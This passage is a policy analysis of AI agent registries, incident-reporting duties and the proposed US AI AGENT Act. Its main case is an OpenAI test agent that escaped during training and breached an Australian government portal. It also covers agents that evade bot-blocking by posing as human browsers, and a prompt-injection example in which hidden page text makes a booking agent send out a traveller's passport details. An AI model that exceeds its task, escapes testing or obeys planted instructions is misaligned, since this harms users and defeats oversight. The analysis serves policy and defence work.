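A registry that listed products might have left this model out, since OpenAI never released it. Leaving it out would have protected the portal only if the portal refused all unlisted software. But the site existed to give the public statistics without a login, and such a rule would also have blocked a health researcher's unlisted script that downloads the figures every month. It would still have admitted any agent that passed for a person using a browser.

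A check on conduct would have had a better chance of preventing the breach. An examiner who tested a model without the usual safeguards might well have refused it access to the open internet. But OpenAI would have had to submit the model during training, long before it became a product. Listing every run is not feasible when one company has billions of them, but listing every model before it gets internet access is. A regulator could enforce such a rule, but a website could not, because it has no view of how a company trains its models.

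The threat of removal is also weak against a company this large. If a registry had delisted OpenAI in September, participating websites would have turned away ChatGPT users who had nothing to do with the breach, while delisting a hobbyist would inconvenience one person. India's regulator suspended template checking within a day when large banks were failing it, and a registry of agents would face the same pressure. Removal would probably fall mainly on small operators, which would entrench large companies even if the written rules treated everybody alike.

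The most direct protection was to repair the portal, because a hostile attacker could have found the same weakness. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, recommends that agencies replace old technology and put fewer systems on the internet. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that several government websites went offline for urgent repairs in October after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

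### Identifying the agent

An identity record would have shown Services Australia whose agent had visited, but only if the agency had checked. It learned of the breach and the operator's name from OpenAI's email, yet the news still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. PM&C attributes the slow response partly to procedures designed for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether an AI company's runaway test was something new, so nobody considered the wider implications at first.

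Identifying agents would help more with finding incidents that nobody has reported. Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, describes how an outsider had to trace the traffic back to OpenAI. If OpenAI's agents had signed every request, the portal's staff could have searched their records for the company's name. A signature proves only who holds the key to a web address, but that would be enough for the staff to know whom to contact.

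The signatures would have to cover models in training as well as products. An agent might omit a signature it was responsible for adding, so the company would need to add it where traffic leaves its network. The signatures would also let a victim compare its own records with the company's account. At present, a company that discovers its own agent's misconduct may be the only party able to describe it.

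### Requiring prompt notice

The review finds that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. Registration would not have changed either unless it came with a duty to report. Suppose, for illustration, that the law had required notice within three days of discovery. OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Australia would still have waited 57 days, because the deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach. Shortening the 54 days before discovery would take a separate duty to monitor agents during training.

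The email also went to the wrong kind of address. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* asks members of the public to report weaknesses "as soon as possible", and an inbox for such tips does not need staff at night. A company reporting that its own agent has broken in needs a phone number that someone answers at any hour. A registry could list contacts for both sides, so that a website can reach an agent's operator and the operator can reach whoever handles incidents at the website. That would be cheap and would not require anyone to block an agent.

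Australia has chosen to put duties on AI companies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans a new regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly, breaking safety and security rules, or refusing independent checks of their models. The rules would apply to every company that develops the most advanced models and wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027, and the penalty amounts are not yet public.

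These duties don't require a general registry, because they apply to a few well-known companies. As with Singapore's codes for online platforms, the cost falls on large firms, not hobbyists. A registry would become useful if Australia later extended the reporting duty to thousands of smaller operators, since a regulator can't enforce it against those it doesn't know about.

A duty to report incidents depends on companies believing that hiding one is risky. Suppose, using invented figures, that the penalty for concealment is 20 million dollars. If victims discover one hidden breach in 50, the expected cost of staying silent is 400,000 dollars, which some companies might accept. If signed requests raise the chance of discovery to one in four, the expected cost is 5 million dollars. An identity record would therefore make the reporting duty much stronger, even though it did not matter much on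 its own in the Medicare case.

Harsh penalties for the breach itself could discourage companies from reporting it, because reporting could expose them to prosecution. The review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model causes. It also proposes exploring legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which would make them less reluctant to report. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues that fines are too small to matter to such wealthy companies and that their leaders should face criminal liability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

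The new offence would come too late to apply to the Medicare breach. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, and it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the same conduct would break the proposed laws.

### Attackers who would never apply

OpenAI searched its own records, reported what it found and apologised. A criminal would do none of this, and would not apply to join a registry.

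The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attackers were pairing automated tools with illicitly resold access or cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. When someone runs an open model on a private computer, no AI company can monitor the traffic, and there is no account to close. A registry would also have no approval to revoke, because the attacker never needed one.

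Resold access is closer to the SIM card trade in Singapore. The attacker's requests reach the AI company through an account somebody else opened, so a check on new customers may have approved a genuine person. The AI company can look for unusual activity on the account and close it. The website under attack cannot see the account unless the AI company shares the customer's identity.

The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that criminal and state-backed hackers are using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack more targets. Australia's cyber agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in the past year, up 80%. Some of that increase may be due to the agency's own efforts, and the count does not show how many of the attacks used agents. However many did, a foreign intelligence service will not give truthful information to a registry.

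Websites have a harder time than phone companies blocking people who never apply for registration. A site could require an identity listed in the registry for risky actions, such as payments, and accept anonymous visitors elsewhere. That would be sensible for a shop, but the Medicare breach happened on pages open to everybody, where attackers can often look for flaws without being asked for identification.

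### Approved agents that follow hidden instructions

An agent can also do harm on a stranger's behalf when its operator and user are honest. The agent's model receives the user's request and the text of the pages it visits as one stream of words, and it cannot always tell which instructions to follow. A stranger can therefore redirect the agent by hiding instructions in a page, a technique called prompt injection.

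Suppose a traveller asks a listed agent to compare hotels. One page contains hidden instructions to send the traveller's passport details to another address, and the agent follows them. The operator is genuine, the signature is valid, and the traveller did ask for help. The page's author benefits from an approval that somebody else earned, as a thief with a stolen messaging account would, but without needing a password.

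An identity record would lead an investigator to the agent's operator here, but the culprit is whoever wrote the page, and no registry of agents lists people who write web pages. The record would still help if the operator had logged the pages its agent read, because several victims' logs might show that their agents had all visited the same page shortly before misbehaving.

A registry could require a test of how often an agent resists such instructions, but a good result might offer less protection than it appears to. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

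chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent resists 99.5% of attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries and a more than 99% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once may keep failing, and one that works once may work on every copy of the agent. A certificate that reported only the average success rate would hide that difference. Limits on what an agent may do without asking would help even when an attack succeeds. In the hotel example, the agent could be blocked from sending passport details until the traveller confirms the recipient.

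A duty to report would help because the same page can mislead many companies' agents. The first operator to notice could warn the others, and a browser or search company could block the page. The duty would need a shared reporting channel and a deadline measured in hours, since a page can keep misleading agents while a company investigates.

The table sets the three kinds of abuse against the three functions a registry might perform or support.

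| Kind of abuse | Entry check | Identity record | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known company's agent exceeds its task, as at the Medicare portal | Little effect, because the company passes; testing each model before it gets internet access might help | Helps a victim find the breach and check the company's account | Large effect on delay after discovery; none before it |
| An attacker who never applies | Works only where a site refuses unlisted visitors and can recognise them | Little effect; resold access may lead to the account holder | None on the attacker; AI companies could report misused accounts |
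| An approved agent obeys instructions hidden in a page | Little effect, unless it includes a test of resistance or limits what the agent may do | Leads to the agent's operator, not the author of the page | Lets one operator warn the rest about the page |

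## The AI AGENT Act: a proposed US government registry

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keep a registry of agents that act for consumers, and would require the largest online platforms to admit registered agents. Cloudflare, by contrast, decides which agents to approve, and websites can still refuse them. The text-message schemes don't guarantee access either, since a phone company or messaging provider can still turn away a registered business.

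Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published the bill as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July. AI AGENT stands for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer. Warner is the only sponsor, and the bill went to the commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was still there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, so a senator would probably have to reintroduce it. The bill remains the most detailed American plan for a government registry of agents.

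### Registration in exchange for access

The discussion draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, covers software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on that user's behalf. Platforms can be shops, social media, personal finance or AI services, and they are large if they had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Smaller websites would not have to admit any agents.

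The AI AGENT Act would let users of a large platform appoint an agent to shop, post and change account settings for them. The platform would have to run an interface for these agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. If the platform gave its own agent a better connection, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent one. In return, a company would have to register with the FTC before its agent could use the interface.

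The agent would owe its user something close to a lawyer's duty of loyalty. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause harm that its operator could reasonably foresee, or depart from the user's directions. It could use personal data only to do the job, not for advertising or sale, and would have to keep a running record of its actions. Users could not waive these protections. Operators could charge users a fee. Warner's office says in *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) that operators might also earn money from advertising that does not track people, or from sales commissions that do not distort the agent's advice.

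| Question | Terms of the June draft | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| What does the FTC check? | It evaluates each registration, may let companies vouch for themselves, and may recognise independent certifiers | The criteria, and what evidence an applicant must supply |
| How long does it take? | Up to 180 days from filing | Whether the agent can start work before then |
| What does it cost? | Platforms may charge for heavy use | Whether the FTC charges for registration |
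| How does an operator lose its place? | The FTC may remove it for breaching the duties to users | The procedure, and any right to a hearing |
| Who pays for an agent's mistake? | A group of federal agencies must develop proposals to prevent such harm | How users, sellers, platforms and operators share the loss |

Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced version describes the same main parts and the same gap about who bears losses. If someone asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it picks one far more expensive than they expected, the bill does not settle who pays.

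### How Amazon can refuse an agent today

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Amazon alleged that the assistant evaded its bot-blocking systems by posing as a person using Google Chrome, and that it exposed customers to security risks. Perplexity replied that the assistant was the customer's authorised representative.

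On 9 March 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which punishes a person who gains unauthorised access. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court treated the assistant as a tool, not a person. When a shopper asks for an item, the browser on the shopper's own computer loads the page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click, but those servers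 never contact Amazon's. So the shopper is the one who enters Amazon's site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice".

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided on the facts before it, and another court might treat an agent that accesses a site from its maker's servers differently. The ruling also doesn't give anyone a right of access, so Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service and block them technically.

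*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had already blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. Amazon had also filed an amended complaint, which alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can shut out Meta, a start-up would probably struggle to negotiate access.

Under Warner's draft, Amazon could refuse an agent if its operator had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, if the customer had withdrawn consent, or if it failed Amazon's published security standards. If Amazon refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to give the operator its reasons and report them to the FTC. The operator would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC.

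Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. Instead, it creates a separate access route for agents. An operator could register and use that route, or keep imitating a person and risk being blocked. The separate route is probably the bill's best idea, because operators currently lose access when they declare their agents, as Chen and colleagues' tests showed. A right of access to the largest platforms would make declaring an agent worthwhile there.

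### Agents that belong to the platforms

The one-page summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, says that under the bill start-ups could compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) makes the case that they cannot do so now. It argues that companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta will by default control the most successful agents, because they already have the users and the records of how people work, which are useful for training agents. These companies can also buy or obstruct small rivals.

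Kapoor and colleagues expect such "platform agents" to make it harder for users to leave a platform. An agent learns its user's habits over years, and a replacement has to start from nothing. A platform can also design its systems to work best with its own agent. People would lose ways to bypass the platform. Someone who liked an Airbnb flat can sometimes arrange the next visit directly with the owner, but the platform has no reason to have its agent suggest this.

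They propose "agent advocates", which would act only for the user and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. To make these possible, they want public access to computing power and to capable AI models that the platforms do not own, open standards for connecting agents safely, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Their argument is a forecast, and Amazon's exclusion of Muse only partly supports it, because Muse is itself the agent of a large platform company.

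The bill would provide much of what they ask for on standards and market rules, but it does not address computing power or models. It would also leave most of the lock-in in place. A user could ask for a record of what an agent had done, but the draft does not require the agent to hand over what it has learned about them. Someone who leaves Muse after three years would still have to teach the next agent their sizes, allergies and budget.

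Large companies could use the right of access too. Meta could register Muse and send it back into Amazon's store, and it has far more lawyers than a newcomer to handle the registration. The equal terms apply only to platform access, so an operator would still have to find its own users, data and models.

The draft has its oddest effects on the agents that Kapoor and colleagues most want to encourage. A user who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider and must register. A programmer who built an agent to reorder cat food would therefore owe themselves a duty of loyalty that they could not waive. Exempting people who run their own agents would remove this burden, but fraudsters would quickly claim the exemption too.

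### What the registry would do about abuse

Warner's office says registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app associated with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. If companies can register by vouching for themselves, however, registration would not have stopped that app, because a dishonest company can promise not to misuse data as easily as an honest one. An evaluation might have caught it, but only if the evaluator had examined how the app handled data, not just what its maker had written.

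Later enforcement looks more useful. An agent that obeyed instructions hidden in a web page would breach its duty to follow the user's directions, and the FTC could hold the operator responsible for a pattern of such breaches. That gives operators a reason to limit what their agents do without asking the user. The FTC would count every affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine.

Platforms would also need to be able to cut off an agent quickly. The draft would let a platform refuse an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraud, so a single theft would not be enough on that ground. But the platform could rely on its security standards instead and keep the agent out during the 14 days its operator has to fix the problem.

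A criminal could avoid all of this by operating an ordinary browser, much as toll scammers avoid the US text-message registry by using iMessage. The registry would also cover only agents that a user has authorised. Warner cited the July attack on Hugging Face when introducing the bill, but the agents that carried it out had escaped from an OpenAI test and were not working for a consumer. Davis Wright Tremaine puts their number at about 700. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) includes a separate bill that would require secure testing of the most advanced models before release. That bill is more relevant to the attack, although in this case the testing itself failed.

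### Four objections and the draft's answers

**Slow approval.** The FTC would have 180 days to evaluate a registration, more than nine times as long as Singapore takes to approve a business and its sender name. The draft does not say what happens if the FTC misses the deadline. It requires an operator to register before its agent uses the interface, but does not say the FTC must have finished its evaluation by then. On a plain reading, an agent could start work the day its operator files the form.

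Warner's own explanations, however, suggest that agents would need approval first. The section-by-section note says that independent certifiers would "accelerate pre-vetting", and the one-page summary describes a registry "swift enough to approve innovative user services". If filing is enough, newcomers would hardly wait, but the registry wouldn't block anyone from entering. If approval comes first, the check could keep out some bad agents, but a new company could lose half a year. A sensible compromise would be to let new agents in at once for low-risk tasks, such as comparing prices, and make those that spend money wait for approval.

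**Fixed compliance costs.** The draft mentions no registration fee, whereas the US text-message scheme charges one. The larger costs would be lawyers, security testing and record-keeping. The duties are the same for operators of every size, so they burden small ones most, as a flat fee does. The fines are fairer, because violations are counted per user and the total therefore grows with the number of people affected.

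Platforms' charges could also hurt newcomers. The draft lets a platform charge agents that make unusually many requests, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of serving them. Cost is easy to check, but the risk criterion might let a platform charge an unknown company more than a famous one. This would resemble the daily text limits in the United States, which start high for publicly traded companies. An operator could ask the FTC to review the charge, but the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to respond.

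Because the draft leaves the criteria to the FTC and the certifiers, large companies would have a strong incentive to help write them. The draft does bar the FTC from recognising a certifier that a single agent company or platform controls, or that earns most of its revenue from one of them. But a certifier that earned 20% of its revenue from each of five large platforms would pass. The rule should also limit the combined share of revenue from large companies, or the certificates could become as meaningless as TRUSTe's.

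Certification would be optional, but the FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with its duties unless someone showed otherwise. Large companies would routinely buy that protection, while small ones might have to do without it. Each platform would also write the security standards that its competitors' agents must meet, though it would have to publish them and limit them to what is reasonably necessary. The FTC could overturn a platform's refusal of an agent if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it. That test favours the platform whenever it can give a plausible reason.

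The registry would give the government a power to exclude operators. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues that the bill may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. A White House that disliked an operator could pressure the officials who decide whether it stays registered. The draft lets the FTC act only on breaches of the duties to users, but a hostile official could interpret "reasonably foreseeable harm" very broadly.

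The draft also gives an operator less protection from the FTC than from a platform such as Amazon. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must give its reasons, allow time to fix the problem and face an appeal, but the draft lets the FTC set its own procedure for removing an operator from the registry. A removed operator could probably sue, but a start-up might run out of money before a court decided. The simplest fix would be to require the same notice, repair period and appeal for FTC removals, with an emergency suspension for agents that are doing serious harm.

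Chaffer objects to all central registries, much as Montes objects to Cloudflare's list, and both prefer open standards for proving who sent an agent. The bill would partly support this approach by directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write such standards. But Amazon could still refuse to accept the proof. The refusal of Muse suggests that a legal authority needs to enforce the right of access, even if the FTC does not have to run the registry.

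Goodman's technical objection seems weaker. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why, but the draft calls only for records of actions. It is far easier to log that an agent bought a kettle for $40 at 9:15 than to explain why it chose that kettle. But the explanation would matter in a dispute over loyalty, because a bad choice and a disloyal one can leave the same log.

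### Matching the burden to the risk

Werbach's *Agents, Inc* offers a way to reduce the fixed costs. It proposes two tiers above the one that only issues a number. The middle tier would record defined facts about the agent and give it legal protections, including limited liability, which courts could set aside in cases of abuse. An operator in the top tier would also have to post a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims, and adopt a dispute-settlement contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects these records to help insurers price the risks of agents, so the system would not depend on a government mandate.

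The cat-food programmer could stay in the lowest tier, a shopping service could choose the middle one, and an agent that moves customers' savings would belong at the top. Warner's draft would let the FTC do something similar by setting special terms for particular commercial settings. But those terms would depend on the type of business, so they would not necessarily help a small operator in a sensitive one.

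Whether the bond would burden small companies more than large ones depends on how its size is set. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surety charges 3% of the bond's value a year. A flat $50,000 bond would cost $1,500 a year, which is $1.50 per customer for a service with 1,000 customers and about a hundredth of a cent per customer for one with 10 million. If the bond instead had to equal 5% of the purchases an agent makes in a month, and each customer spent $200 a month through it, both services would pay 30 cents per customer a year. The second design would not favour the larger company if the surety charged both the same rate, but the surety might well charge a newcomer more.

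### A two-person start-up applies

Two founders have built an agent that reorders household goods on a large shopping platform. The 180 days and the 14 days below come from the draft. Everything else is an assumption:

- Congress passes the June draft unchanged, and the FTC charges nothing to register.
- A lawyer and an outside security test cost $16,000, and the founders live on $300 a day between them.
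- The platform takes 7 days to check a new agent.
- The FTC takes the full 180 days to evaluate a registration and 90 days to decide an appeal, which the founders win.
- Once the agent has access, 1,000 customers each pay $10 a month from the first day.

| What happens | Days before the first sale | Cash needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may start once the founders file | 7 | $18,100 |
| The FTC must evaluate it first | 187 | $72,100 |
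| The platform then refuses it, and the founders fix the fault in 14 days | 201 | $76,300 |
| The platform refuses it, and the founders appeal instead | 277 | $99,100 |

Founders with $50,000 in savings could afford only the quickest route.

Whether the Act helps the founders depends on what the platform would have done without it. Over three years, the 1,000 customers would bring in $360,000. Suppose that without the Act the platform would either tolerate the agent from the first day, at no extra cost, or block it for good. The quickest route leaves the founders with about $342,000 after the $16,000, so they gain from the Act if the chance of a block exceeds 5%. That chance would have to be at least 22% with a full evaluation and 30% with an appeal. These figures leave out living costs, which the founders would have either way. On Amazon, which has already blocked Meta's agent, the chance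 of a block is surely higher than 30%. On a platform that welcomes outside agents, the founders gain little from registering, and the Act would hurt them if the platform began turning away unregistered agents it used to tolerate.

One clause could stop the founders even if the FTC works quickly. The draft forbids an agent to pass its user's authority to another company's AI system unless the user specifically agrees and that company accepts the same duties. A two-person firm almost certainly rents its AI model from a larger company, such as OpenAI or Google. If the FTC decided that sending a customer's instructions to that model transfers authority, the founders would have to persuade their supplier to accept a duty of loyalty to their 1,000 customers. The supplier would have little reason to agree, especially if it sold its own shopping agent. Meta could avoid this problem by running Muse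 on its own model.
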